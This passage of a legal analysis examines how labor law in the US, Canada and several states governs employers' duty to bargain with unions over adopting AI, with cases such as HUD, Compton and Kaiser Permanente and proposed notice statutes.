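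Neither the NLRB nor the FLRA appears to have decided, in 2025 or 2026, whether an employer must bargain over a decision to replace employees' work with AI. In its *2026 Legislative Priority* (2026), IFPTE Local 777, a federal employees' union, was still asking Congress to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, or at least to tell the FLRA through a "sense of Congress" provision that it is one. The request suggests that the union considers the question unsettled.

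The closest decision is from June 2024. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was introducing a software platform at call centers that deal with federally insured mortgages. According to AFGE, the staff's union, HUD wanted nearly 600 employees to train AI models that would eventually take over parts of their jobs. The union says it learned of this plan only after a mediation session, when HUD handed over documents it had refused to provide. Talks broke down and HUD put its final offer into effect.

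FLRA's *U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development* gives little guidance on which AI decisions are negotiable, because the ruling is about keeping promises in negotiations and does not mention AI. An administrative law judge found that HUD had bargained in bad faith, but HUD had admitted this by failing to answer the complaint. The judge recommended an order to resume negotiations but declined to require bargaining over the union's six latest proposals, one of which would have spent savings from the project on cash awards and pay increases. HUD remained free to argue that any of them was not negotiable. The ruling is much narrower than the union's announcement, which said that the FLRA had ordered HUD to resume bargaining after the agency refused to bargain over AI data rights.

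### Four hard cases

Without rulings on AI, the older tests are the best guide to how disputes may be decided. They are fairly clear about software that scores employees, such as a system the benefits agency might buy to rate each clerk on speed and accuracy. A private employer that used the scores to set quotas or discipline people would probably have to bargain over that decision itself, because the Supreme Court treated production quotas and work rules as almost wholly about employment. Its reason for buying the software would matter little. Hughes's advice on monitoring suggests that a California agency would also have to negotiate. An employer that ran the scores only to test the product, and showed them to no manager, would not yet have changed anything for the clerks.

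A federal agency would be in a stronger position, since it may refuse to discuss technology and has reserved authority to direct and discipline employees. The union could propose a procedure, such as letting a clerk see her score and the cases behind it before a manager acts on it. A proposal that managers ignore the scores would come much closer to excessive interference. The Kansas factors also help the union less here than in a layoff, because a clerk has some control over how fast she works, but none over a wrong score.

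AI that takes over a task is harder to classify. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan's health department has begun using an AI tool that helps employees review food-benefit cases line by line and check payments before they go out. SEIU Local 517M, a union of Michigan state employees, maintains that AI is subcontracting whenever it does work that a civil service employee would otherwise do, according to *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026), published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that opposes the claim. The state's Civil Service Commission, which sets employment rules for about 50,000 people, formed a task force in May 2026 to review how it handles contracting. The commission's resolution does not mention AI, but the union wants the task force to examine how departments use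 it. If the commission accepted the union's definition, its rules on when an agency may outsource work would apply to AI that does employees' work.

Under private-sector law, there is a good argument for treating AI adoption like subcontracting. A company that subscribes to an AI service by the month may invest no more capital than Fibreboard did when it hired a contractor for its costs plus a fixed fee. The software may do the same work in the same office, and the company may want it for the same reason, to cut labor costs. But Justice Stewart accepted the Fibreboard ruling because the company had substituted one group of workers for another, and he considered the decision to adopt labor-saving machines outside the duty to bargain. Whether AI use fits the definition also depends on what employees would otherwise have done. Michigan's department wants to review more cases than it could before.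 If its staff would never have reached the additional cases, the software has not taken that work from anyone.

A federal union would gain little by winning the argument that using AI counts as subcontracting, because Section 7106 reserves decisions about contracting out to management, just as it reserves the assignment of work. The union would still have to propose a procedure or an arrangement for the affected employees.

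When AI arrives through a vendor update, it is unclear whether the employer has decided anything. The clerks' word processor might start offering to draft refusal letters because the vendor added AI to a product the agency licensed years ago. In *California Is Preparing for AI's Impact on Workers*, Choi (2026), from the same management-side firm as Hughes, advises public employers that they may have to bargain over workload, job duties, performance expectations or monitoring even where management is free to adopt the technology.

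If clerks may ignore the new feature, a union in a California city or county would struggle to show a significant and adverse effect. If a manager then requires everyone to use it and raises the daily quota from 20 applications to 30, the manager has clearly made a decision that changes both the workload and a work rule. The union therefore has a better case against the new quota than against the update. A federal union has another reason to object to the quota, because under the Kansas test it must identify a management right whose use caused the harm, and a change the vendor made on its own is hard to describe as the use of a management right.

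Updates also complicate agreements about a particular project, because a union that negotiates over the first version of a system may have to bargain again when the system changes. In the HUD case, the department objected to bargaining over unspecified "advanced technologies" and over a related project that the parties had excluded from their talks.

The most difficult case is a layoff some time after adoption. If the agency eliminates 30 clerks' jobs eighteen months after it switches the system on, it can say that the layoffs follow from a decision it made long ago. The union can reply that reducing the staff is a new decision, and one about labor costs. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003). The cinema chain attributed layoffs of its projectionists to better technology, but it had installed that technology years earlier, so the technology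 didn't explain the timing of the layoffs. The court concluded that the chain was simply trying to cut labor costs and should have bargained over the decision.

In a federal agency this argument would fail, because the statute reserves layoffs to management regardless of motive. The union would do better to raise the matter when the agency adopts the software. The Kansas test covers foreseeable as well as actual harm, so the union can propose a right to return to vacant posts before anyone has lost a job, if it can show that job losses are likely. In the private sector, a union that waits risks losing its right to bargain. The Supreme Court noted in 1981 that the NLRB had sometimes treated a union's failure to request talks about a coming shutdown or transfer as a waiver of that right.

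### Replacing motive with cause

Private-sector unions rarely know why an employer bought a system, and with AI the reasons are often mixed. Under a proposed causal test, unions would not have to prove those reasons. The employer would have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI if the adoption directly caused layoffs or if the employer projected that layoffs would follow. A milder version would only presume a duty to bargain in these cases, and the employer could rebut that presumption by proving that labor costs played no part in its decision.

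The argument for the test is that layoffs, unlike motives, can be observed. An employer that dismisses people as soon as the software starts working has most likely bought it to replace them, and the Fibreboard ruling requires bargaining in that situation. An employer that keeps its staff is more likely to be changing its product or service, which remains management's decision. The test would therefore produce results similar to those under current law, with less litigation over executives' motives. A dependable right to negotiate might also make unions less inclined to demand outright bans, such as the one on fully automated equipment in the International Longshoremen's Association's contract.

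If the benefits agency were a private company and dismissed 30 clerks in the month it switched the system on, the presumption would favor the union. The company might answer that it bought the system to halve the waiting time for applicants. But if it had also budgeted for a smaller payroll, it could not show that labor costs played no part in the decision, and the presumption would stand.

The 1981 decision is an obstacle to both versions. Giving up the nursing home contract directly caused about 35 dismissals, yet the Court did not require bargaining over that decision. Causation alone therefore cannot be the general rule for management decisions. A board that adopted the test would have to explain why AI should be treated differently. The footnote on automation permits different treatment but gives no reason for it.

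The Court also rejected a presumption much like the one in the milder version. The lower court had presumed that an employer must bargain over closing part of its business unless it could show that bargaining would serve no purpose. The Supreme Court objected that an employer could not tell beforehand whether its reasons were good enough. If it guessed wrong, it might owe substantial back pay to people who would have lost their jobs anyway. The causal test partly meets this objection, since an employer usually knows its own staffing plans better than it can predict how a judge will view its finances. But the duty is useful only if it applies before adoption, and an employer that does not yet know how often the software makes mistakes may honestly have no staffing forecast.

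Employers could also avoid the test by waiting. An agency that leaves posts unfilled as clerks retire can cut 30 jobs over two years without laying anyone off. A long gap can currently help the union, as the projectionists' case shows, but it would hurt the union under a strict requirement of direct causation. The test would not cover scores, quotas or monitoring that leave everyone employed, so those would still need the older distinction between work rules and business decisions. It also would not help employees of the federal government or Washington State, because statutes limit their bargaining over technology whatever the employer's motive and however many jobs are lost.

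## Notice and delay: when the employer may go ahead

A duty to bargain over effects can slow a deployment only if the employer must wait for the talks to end or expects to be penalized for not waiting. PERB, California's labor board, has ruled many times on whether employers must wait. Suppose the benefits agency is in California, signs its software contract on July 1, and plans to start using the software on December 1.

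### From notice to the first day of use

The agency must tell the union once it has made a firm decision with reasonably foreseeable effects on working conditions. *California State University Must Bargain Over Increase In Workload* explains how PERB applied this standard to an executive order that increased mental health services at the university. The university didn't have to negotiate over the order itself, but it could foresee that its clinicians' workweek would grow from 40 hours to between 44 and 46, so it had to give their union notice and a chance to negotiate before the increase. The benefits agency has made a firm decision by July 1 at the latest. If its director approved the purchase in May, the union could argue that the duty to give notice began then.

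The union must then demand to bargain. It should name the effects it wants to discuss, such as retraining, daily quotas and discipline for errors that began with the software, because a vague demand gives the agency a reason to spend weeks asking what the union means. The union will also request information, including the vendor's error rates and the agency's staffing forecast. It can't make a sensible proposal about retraining until it knows which jobs will shrink, so a slow reply from the agency uses up part of the five months.

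If the two sides agree, the agency starts on December 1 on the agreed terms. If they don't, its next step depends on the subject. The agency would probably have to bargain over a new daily quota itself, because the quota is a work rule. On such a subject, a California public employer must complete the state's impasse procedures (mediation, then factfinding) before it can impose its offer. PERB treats a unilateral change before then as an unfair practice in itself unless the employer has a valid defense. That rule was at issue in *Moreno Valley Unified School Dist. v. Public Employment Relations Bd* (1983).

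These procedures can be slow. In a 1983 dispute, a college district asked PERB to declare an impasse on July 5, met a mediator in August and reached factfinding on October 31. If the benefits agency reached impasse on December 1 and moved at the same pace, it couldn't impose the quota before the end of March. PERB long regarded the duty to bargain as dormant during this period. According to a summary by the law firm AALRR, *PERB Clarifies Employer Bargaining Obligations During Impasse Resolution Proceedings* (2026), PERB ruled in 2026 that the usual tests of good faith continue to apply, so an employer can no longer go through the procedures having already decided the outcome.

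The agency may be able to move sooner on a decision that belongs to management alone, such as replacing manual processing with software.

### Three conditions for going ahead early

The rule comes from the same college district's dispute. Compton Community College District had overestimated its tuition income, lost state funding and discovered a $409,000 accounting error. The law required it to file a balanced budget by early September 1983. On May 26 it warned its support staff's union that more layoffs were likely. The union canceled a meeting, kept changing its negotiators and, as far as the record shows, never made a proposal about the layoffs. The district eliminated one and a half positions at the end of July and six and a half at the end of September, before the impasse procedures ended.

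PERB (1989) held that the district could decide on layoffs alone and had only to give reasonable notice and an opportunity to bargain over the effects. It then set three conditions, all of which an employer must meet to carry out such a decision before effects bargaining ends:

1. The starting date is not arbitrary. It rests on an immutable deadline, or on a managerial interest so important that further delay would effectively undermine the employer's right to make the decision.
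2. The employer gives notice of the decision and the date early enough for meaningful negotiations beforehand.
3. The employer negotiates in good faith before the date, and continues afterward on any subject that going ahead has not necessarily resolved.

The district met all three. It needed to cut spending before the budget deadline, gave the union two months' warning of the July layoffs and four months' warning of the September layoffs, and remained willing to talk.

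The benefits agency would find the first condition the hardest to meet. It might point to the savings it loses each month, but a four-month wait would cost it only $800,000 out of $7.2 million, which would hardly undermine its right to adopt the system. It would have a better case if the maker of its old case-management system were ending support on December 31, or if a new statute required faster decisions from January. It is less clear that a deadline in the vendor's contract would help, because the union could reply that the agency created that deadline by signing before it talked to anyone. The Compton decision doesn't settle that argument, because the district's deadline came from the law.

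The second condition should be easy to meet. If the agency gives notice on July 1, the union has five months, longer than the Compton union had for either round of layoffs. But the notice has to be informative. If the agency announced only "a new productivity tool" and didn't mention that it would draft decisions, the union would have nothing to negotiate about. The agency would also clearly fail the condition if the clerks first heard of the system in mid-November, from an invitation to a training session.

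The University of California failed to meet the third condition. In 2020 it ordered all students, faculty and staff living, learning or working on its premises to get a flu vaccination by November 1. PERB ruled in 2021 that the university could not implement the order early, because it had not bargained in good faith over its effects. An agency that withheld its staffing forecast all autumn would risk the same ruling, so the union's information requests also affect when the agency may start.

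The duty to continue talks after December 1 is especially useful with AI. It may take a few months of working with the software to learn how often clerks have to correct its drafts, and that figure determines whether a quota of thirty applications a day is reasonable.

Under these conditions the agency largely controls how long it waits. It can shorten the delay by giving notice early and bargaining honestly, and a union cannot prolong it by staying away from meetings. Hughes applies the conditions to AI and predicts that bargaining duties will probably slow adoption by public agencies but not necessarily stop it.

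The Compton district lost on another point, its cut in the yearly contribution to each employee's benefits from $2,682 to $2,500. Benefits are themselves a subject of bargaining, so the three conditions did not apply, and the district should have completed the impasse procedures first. PERB would have excused the cut only in an actual emergency that left no real alternative and no time to negotiate, and this crisis had developed over months. PERB also refused to treat the union's disorganization as a waiver of its rights, attributing it to "inexperience and ineptitude". One member dissented on both points. Under this decision, the benefits agency might lawfully switch on the software on December 1 and still have to keep the old quota until spring.

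### When adoption becomes implementation

In January 2026, the California Court of Appeal ruled on how early a union can complain, in *Trustees of California State University v. Public Employment Relations Board*. In February 2023, the university had relaxed its vaccination rules for students entering from that fall, requiring only hepatitis B vaccination, and only for students under 19. The faculty union learned of the change within two weeks and demanded to bargain over the health and safety effects on its members. The university replied that a policy for students was not a subject of bargaining, but offered to meet to hear the union's concerns. The union declined and filed a charge on March 8.

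According to LCW's *Court Of Appeal Affirms Duty To Bargain Effects Of Student Vaccine Policy* (2026), a summary by Hughes's law firm, the court agreed with PERB that the policy required effects bargaining. Witnesses had testified that weaker requirements could lower immunity on campus and put faculty with weak immune systems at greater risk. A decision about other people can therefore give employees a right to bargain. This would help the clerks if, for example, they received more incomplete applications because of a new online form for claimants.

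The court nevertheless set aside PERB's finding that the university had broken the law. It held that adopting the policy did not amount to implementing it, and it found no substantial evidence that the university had taken concrete steps to implement it before March 8. It also held that the university had not refused to bargain, because it had twice offered to meet and clarify the demand.

If the clerks' union filed a charge on July 15, it would probably lose for the same reasons. By then the agency would only have signed a contract. The union would do better to accept any meeting it is offered, put its demands in writing and watch for the first concrete step. With software, that step may come well before the official starting date. The agency might send the vendor thousands of the clerks' past decisions in August, order staff to attend training in September and have ten clerks test the system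 on real applications in October. The vaccination case gives no direct guidance on which of these steps would count as implementation, but the union could most easily base a charge on the October test, since it changes how some clerks work.

The ruling lets an employer commit its money before it bargains, which makes it harder for a union to get a different product or a smaller purchase. The effect on terms is less clear. If the agency must pay the vendor from July whether or not it uses the software, each month of delay costs it a fee as well as the lost savings, which gives it more reason to settle quickly.

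### Fixed notice periods

PERB requires sufficient notice but leaves each employer to judge how much is sufficient. Legislators and officials in several places have instead proposed or adopted fixed notice periods. These differ in length, in which event the notice must precede, and in what the employer must do after giving notice.

A September 2025 directive from Washington State's budget office requires state agencies to give unions six months' notice before using generative AI that will cause "a consequential change" in wages, hours or working conditions, the Washington State Standard reports. The union may then demand to bargain over the use of the technology. The directive also requires human review when agencies use such systems for employment-related decisions. But a directive can't repeal the 2002 statute that forbids state agencies to bargain over technology, so it is unclear how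 far talks could go beyond the technology's effects. A later administration could also withdraw the directive.

California's AB 2656 would have required state and local employers to give a union 45 days' written notice of any action to "develop, purchase, or require the use of" generative AI for work that the union's members do, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2656* (2026). An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026), had also covered "implementation" and "utilization". Under the final wording, a vendor's update that clerks did not have to use would probably not have triggered the duty. The bill required nothing after the notice. PORAC's *AB 2656 Overview Fact Sheet*, from the association of police unions that sponsored the bill, stressed that employers would only have to send a simple email and would not have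 to bargain. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 2, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2656* (2026).

New York State Senate's *S. 10025* (2026), a bill introduced in April, is far more demanding. A public employer would have to notify the union twelve months before starting any procurement process for AI that eliminates jobs, changes the nature of the work or requires training. Even a request for information from vendors would count as procurement. The notice would have to analyze the effects on workers, identify gaps in their skills and state the retraining budget. The employer would then have to bargain over acquiring the product as well as implementing it, which amounts to decision bargaining.

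For decades, the Canada Labour Code has had a general rule on new technology in federally regulated industries such as banking, telecommunications and airlines. An employer with a union contract must give 120 days' written notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees under the contract. The union then has 30 days to ask the federal labor board for permission to reopen bargaining before the contract expires. The board may agree if the change is likely to substantially harm a significant number of employees.

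Once the union has applied, the employer may not make the change until the board rejects the application, the parties reach agreement, or they complete the steps required before a lawful strike or lockout. If the employer gives no notice, the board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the employer to take back displaced employees and repay their lost wages. These rules do not apply if the union contract has its own procedure for settling such disputes. The rules also define technological change as the introduction of equipment or material of a different nature or kind, so an employer could argue that they don't cover an AI feature added to its existing software.

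The table applies each rule to the benefits agency, assuming that the agency sends its first request for information to vendors on January 1, six months before it signs.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | What the union can do next | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington directive, six months | June 1, a month before signing | Demand to bargain | Issued September 2025 |
| California AB 2656, 45 days | May 17, about six weeks before signing | Nothing beyond its existing rights | Vetoed September 2026 |
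| New York S. 10025, twelve months | January 1 of the previous year | Bargain over purchase and use | Introduced April 2026 |
| Canada Labour Code, 120 days | August 3, about a month after signing | Apply to reopen bargaining, which puts the change on hold | Law |

California's 45 days would give the clerks earlier warning than Canada's 120, because the Californian period is counted back from the purchase and the Canadian one from the change itself. But the Canadian union would have much more control over timing. It could stop the agency from starting on December 1 by applying to the board, whereas the Californian notice period would end on schedule.

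California did enact a weaker bill. Employers covered by the state's mass-layoff law must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the final version of SB 951, an employer whose layoff results wholly or substantially from automation must add details to that notice, including which job functions it will automate, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The legislature dropped earlier provisions that required a separate notice before technological displacement and, at larger employers, gave affected workers the right to bid first on other positions. If the benefits agency were a company that laid off 30 clerks eighteen months after it started using the system, and the layoff was large enough to require notice, the clerks would learn the official reason two months before the layoff, too late to influence the deployment.

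### What happens to an employer that does not wait

An employer has little reason to wait if a violation costs it less than the delay. When an employer acts unilaterally, PERB usually orders it to restore the status quo and compensate employees for their losses. The Compton district had to repay the benefits it cut from September 6, 1983 until July 1, 1988, when the next agreement on record took effect. At $182 a year, that came to about $880 for each employee, plus 10% interest. The sum was small, but it kept growing until the parties settled, which gave the district a reason to reach an agreement.

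Unions can expect less when the employer was entitled to make the decision and failed only to discuss its effects. In the flu vaccination case, PERB's *Notice to Employees* (2021) told staff that the university would compensate them for their losses, with 7% interest. The California Faculty Association's *Court of Appeal Will Consider Arguments on CSU Effort* reports that in the student vaccination case, the judge who first heard the charge ordered the university to rescind the policy, but PERB declined to require this. PERB instead ordered the university to bargain and to reimburse the union for wasted resources and other harm. The court then vacated the compensation too, leaving the union with only a ruling that the effects were bargainable, almost three years after the university adopted the policy.

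With AI, restoring the status quo may be easy or nearly impossible, depending on what the employer changed. The agency could cancel an unlawful quota overnight. But switching off the whole system a year after 30 clerks had left would create a backlog of unpaid benefits, and a board would have good reason to hesitate to impose that on claimants. An agency that foresees this gains by moving fast and making the change hard to reverse. The union's case for an order to stop is therefore strongest in the first weeks of use, but boards seldom rule that quickly. PERB decided the Compton case more than five years after the events, and in that time an AI system would probably be replaced several times.

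In *Transmarine Navigation* (1968), the NLRB adopted what is now the standard private-sector remedy for failing to bargain over the effects of a closure or layoff. The decision to close or lay off stands, but the employer must bargain over the effects and pay the dismissed workers their normal wages from five days after the NLRB's ruling. The payments stop when the parties agree or reach a genuine impasse, or if the union fails to ask for talks promptly or to bargain in good faith. Workers receive at least two weeks' pay. The remedy is meant to restore some of the bargaining power the union had before its members lost their jobs.

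If the benefits agency were a private company that dismissed 30 clerks earning $1,000 a week, the minimum penalty would be $60,000. Even if the employer were certain to pay it, that is far less than the $350,000 the union could expect to win from a four-month delay. The employer might have to pay more if talks dragged on, but it could usually limit the amount by bargaining properly once the NLRB had ruled. The order to reinstate the Fibreboard workers went much further, because their employer should have bargained over the decision itself.

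### The complaint that bargaining comes after rollout

Washington's bill on AI bargaining, HB 1622, passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate. Later that year, April Sims, president of the Washington State Labor Council, told the state's AI task force that agencies already had to bargain over changes to wages, hours and working conditions, but that without the bill "that bargaining happens after implementation". She added that workers who are included from the start can identify risks and will have more trust in a system they have to operate. According to the Washington State Standard, opponents, including business groups and city officials, told legislators that the bill would give workers too much power over managers and could delay innovation.

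The Californian cases show that PERB expects notice and negotiation before the change, so they do not support Sims's complaint as a statement of the law there. Her complaint is plausible as a description of practice, although she offered no figures. Employers decide for themselves whether effects are foreseeable enough to require notice, and a union that disagrees may not learn of the software until its members are using it.

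Employers' lawyers answer that new notice laws would repeat existing duties. In Bloomberg Law's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026), Alexander Volberding and Gabriella Kamran, who advise California agencies, point out that cities and counties must already notify unions of changes to job duties or workload. They concede that there may be no precedent applying this principle to AI. They also expect AB 2656 to take agencies time and money and to delay decisions. The objections about duplication and cost can both be right if the bill would mainly have added notices about AI that changes nobody's working conditions. They describe permit software in Los Angeles County that finds errors in an application before it reaches an employee and cuts processing time in half. It is hard to say whether such a tool does the employee's work or only improves the applications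 she receives, so a cautious agency would send the notice.

The risk of delay seems modest for a 45-day notice period. Since January 2026, California's AB 339 has required the same notice before an agency seeks contractors for work its employees do. Volberding and Kamran report that public agencies find this burdensome, but they do not estimate how many days it adds. If an agency notified its union while still comparing vendors, the 45 days could end before it was ready to sign. New York's twelve months would be much harder to accommodate, because the agency could not ask vendors what they sell until the year was over, and the products described in its notice might no longer be on the market.

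## Terms won on AI in public services and health care

A delay gives a union time to bargain, but what the union gains depends on the wording of the agreement. AI agreements range from promises of discussion to limits that an arbitrator can apply. A union that thinks the employer has broken its contract usually files a grievance, a formal complaint that can end in arbitration. The arbitrator has to decide whether the employer did what it promised, and a vague promise leaves little to rule on.

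A memorandum from Harvard University (2026) promises discussion in unusually plain terms. A union had proposed contract language on AI, which Harvard rejected. The memorandum lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union take concerns to an existing committee "for discussion". The union would have grounds to complain if Harvard refused to meet, but not if Harvard listened and changed nothing.

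The table shows weak and strong versions of the terms unions most often seek, as the clerks' union might propose them to the benefits agency.

| Kind of term | Promise to discuss or to try | Promise an arbitrator could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency will keep the union informed about AI | The agency will notify the union 60 days before clerks use a new AI tool |
| Joint committee | The committee may discuss AI | The committee meets monthly, and the agency answers its recommendations in writing |
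| Training | The agency values training | Every clerk gets 20 paid hours before her quota changes |
| Human review | AI will support clerks' judgment | A clerk reads every refusal before it goes out |
| Monitoring | The agency will use scores responsibly | No clerk faces discipline because of an AI score alone |
| Jobs and pay | The agency does not intend AI to replace clerks | The system will cause no layoffs or pay cuts during this contract |

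These terms constrain the agency in different ways. Notice requirements restrict when it may act, and training commitments take up part of its budget. Human review and limits on monitoring govern how it runs the system, while a job guarantee restricts what it can do with the savings. A committee constrains the agency least, even in the strong version, because the agency may answer every recommendation with a refusal.

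It is hard to say how common each kind is. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, has compiled examples of contract clauses on workplace technology, which show what unions have won but not what share of all contracts contain such terms. Equitable Growth (2026), an economic research organization, draws on this collection and notes that unions of public employees, nurses and professional athletes are among those negotiating these provisions. New cases keep appearing. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) covers a new contract with AI protections at Allegheny General Hospital, and *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) describes unions at the University of Pittsburgh that are still seeking them.

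Counting AI clauses would also miss older terms that apply to AI without mentioning it. CUPE's *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, a guide from Canada's largest public-sector union, tells local branches that no single "AI clause" exists and that they must review their whole contract. The guide recommends, for example, using bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing members' work to AI, much as the Michigan state employees' union hopes to do.

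### Pennsylvania: a side letter and a joint group

In January 2024, Pennsylvania became the first state to make an agreement with OpenAI and began testing ChatGPT with 175 employees in 14 agencies. Steve Catanese is president of SEIU Local 668, which represents about 10,000 state workers, including those who process benefits. He feared for his members' jobs and asked the state for an agreement to protect them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026), the state and the union reached a deal after a winter of discussions.

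The deal, announced in March 2025, consists of two documents. One is a public letter to state employees in which Governor Josh Shapiro made eight commitments on AI. He wrote that the state would use it to raise productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". This describes an aim, so a layoff would contradict it only if its purpose was to replace people with AI. The other document is a side letter, which supplements a union contract. *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, a Partnership on AI case study based on interviews with both sides, describes it as binding. A later governor could presumably drop Shapiro's commitments more easily than the side letter.

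The agreement with the union provides that "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs". It also defines a public employee as a person, which could stop a future administration from arguing that software can fill a post. Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who both advised the union, add in *Bargaining Victory* that the deal has no end date, provides for human involvement at every step and requires monitoring for bias.

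The human review term is probably the easiest to enforce, because the union can look for output that nobody checked. The quality of the checking is harder to enforce. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, asked in the Inquirer whether reviewers of AI output are trained well enough to notice subtle errors. If the benefits agency had the same term but gave each clerk two minutes per draft, it might comply with the wording and still miss most errors.

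The deal also created a Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, made up of union members and managers from the Department of Human Services. Miller and Conti-Cook describe it as a worker board that will oversee how the state deploys AI tools. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* describes it more modestly, as a group that meets regularly to give employees "a greater voice". Neither description mentions a power to delay or stop a tool, so the group's role looks like consultation.

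There is some evidence that consultation changed a deployment. The Commonwealth reports that in 2025 the group discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and that officials used this input in improving COMPASS, the state's online benefits system. The improvements were meant to speed up applications and reduce errors in food benefits. But this is the employer's account, and it doesn't identify any feature that the caseworkers added, removed or changed.

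The deal doesn't appear to have slowed adoption. About a year later, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI, roughly seventeen times as many as in the pilot, and another 6,500 had enrolled in the training the state requires before use. There is no sign that the state wanted to expand faster, though it might have done so without the deal.

It is also unclear how much the union changed the terms. Shapiro had issued an executive order on generative AI in 2023, before the pilot began, and officials maintain that AI has improved efficiency without eliminating jobs, so the state might have kept both the jobs and the human review on its own. The union most clearly added a binding agreement, which would matter if a later administration had different plans. Catanese does not consider the protections "fully guaranteed forever", but as far as he knows, no other state government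 has agreed to AI protections in bargaining with a union.

The union apparently got this deal without a strike or a legal ruling. Its leverage may have come partly from publicity. An elected governor benefits from having the union president beside him when he announces an AI program, as Catanese was in March 2025. This would work less well with an employer that doesn't need the union's approval.

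### Kaiser Permanente: a seat at an early stage

Kaiser Permanente is a nonprofit health organization that insures and treats 12.9 million people and employs more than 240,000. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. Kaiser is a private employer, so the Alliance can strike. The company and its unions have also run a formal partnership since 1997. One of their first agreements, still in force, protected employees against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. The two sides had therefore largely settled the most contentious question about AI, layoffs, before they discussed AI.

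*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks from direct observation, though the researchers did not observe management's private meetings. Between May and August 2025, seventeen union and seventeen management representatives met six times, for two or three days each. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone argues over wording. The researchers were close to the process, as Thomas Kochan had presented his group's framework for worker involvement to both sides, who later drew on it in the agreement. Kaiser and the Alliance could also suggest changes to the draft report. The researchers conclude that ordinary bargaining could not have produced this result, but this is an opinion because they had no similar negotiation to compare it with.

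The unions made several requests that they did not get in full:

- They asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that it might not be feasible, and Kaiser's regions and units often buy technology separately.
- They wanted to be involved from "inception", by which they meant the stage at which Kaiser defines a problem and considers possible solutions. Some managers thought the earliest realistic stage was planning the implementation.
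- They wanted staff to be able to "override" AI recommendations. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, but the unions also represent many people without licenses.
- They asked to join Kaiser's existing technology committees. Managers objected that these committees deal with confidential, financial and highly technical matters.

One manager also warned that "inception" is hard to define and that putting the word in a contract could lead to frustration and grievances. Pilots begin in many places, and the union could always say that Kaiser had involved it too late. This was a practical objection, but the possibility of a grievance would also have made the term worth having, because without it Kaiser decides for itself what counts as early.

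The agreed text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), creates a task force, with five members from each side, to discuss technology projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and make recommendations. The task force can identify training needs, but other departments write the training plans. The parties also agreed to strengthen Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams so that they can suggest uses for AI. In these teams, staff and managers from one department discuss how to improve their work. The unions got a statement that AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", with the ability to intervene "as appropriate", rather than a right to override.

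The most specific promise is that Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" of any new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance. The union can pursue disputes over this promise only through the procedures in its local contracts. If Kaiser installed such a system without telling anyone, a local union would have a good case. But local practice determines when and how Kaiser must tell the union, and the promise doesn't limit what Kaiser may do with the results. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the rest of the opening statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

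The agreement does preserve one stronger right, to local notice and bargaining over effects. Discussion in the task force does not replace it, so Kaiser can't refuse a demand to bargain on the grounds that five union leaders have already heard about the project.

The parties settled the AI text on August 22, 2025, but their dispute over wages lasted until the following March. The Alliance unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck again for four weeks at the start of 2026. In February, Kaiser ended national bargaining and negotiated separately with each local union. The unions accepted the 21.5% raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced on April 16 that members had ratified 52 local contracts, and the parties attached the AI agreement to each one. Because the AI terms were agreed before the strikes, this case is not evidence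 of what a strike can win on AI. The ability to strike may still have made Kaiser more willing to negotiate, and Kochan and colleagues think that worker voice needs such leverage as well as formal structures.

The agreement gave Kaiser and the unions 120 days from ratification, until mid-August 2026, to set up the task force. When Kochan and colleagues published their report in July, they were still advising on who should sit on the task force, and they described no AI system that the agreement had changed. They thought the management members should include the executives who decide which technology to buy, because few of them had taken part in the talks. Without them, the task force might make recommendations to people who have already signed a contract with the vendor.

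The task force's expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation, so the parties did not mean it to slow AI down. The unions argued that early involvement would save time by revealing design flaws before Kaiser had to fix them. They also argued that employees would be more open to AI if union leaders they knew could reassure them, and managers seemed to accept this. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) presents the effect of reassurance as a research finding, but in the report itself it is an untested claim by union negotiators. If managers believe the claim, the unions still gain leverage, because they can withhold the reassurance.

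### Ontario: an arbitration board declines to add AI

Hospital employees in Ontario cannot strike. If they and their employers cannot agree on a contract, the Hospital Labour Disputes Arbitration Act requires interest arbitration, in which a board sets the terms. The Ontario Nurses' Association, the province's nurses' union, is challenging the Act under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and argues that its members need "real bargaining power" (ONA, 2026).

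OPSEU, a union of more than 200,000 public-sector workers in Ontario, took an AI clause through this procedure in 2026 (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026). The case covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals, which the Ontario Hospital Association represented. One of about 20 non-wage issues was OPSEU's request for a term requiring hospitals to notify the union whenever they anticipated using AI.

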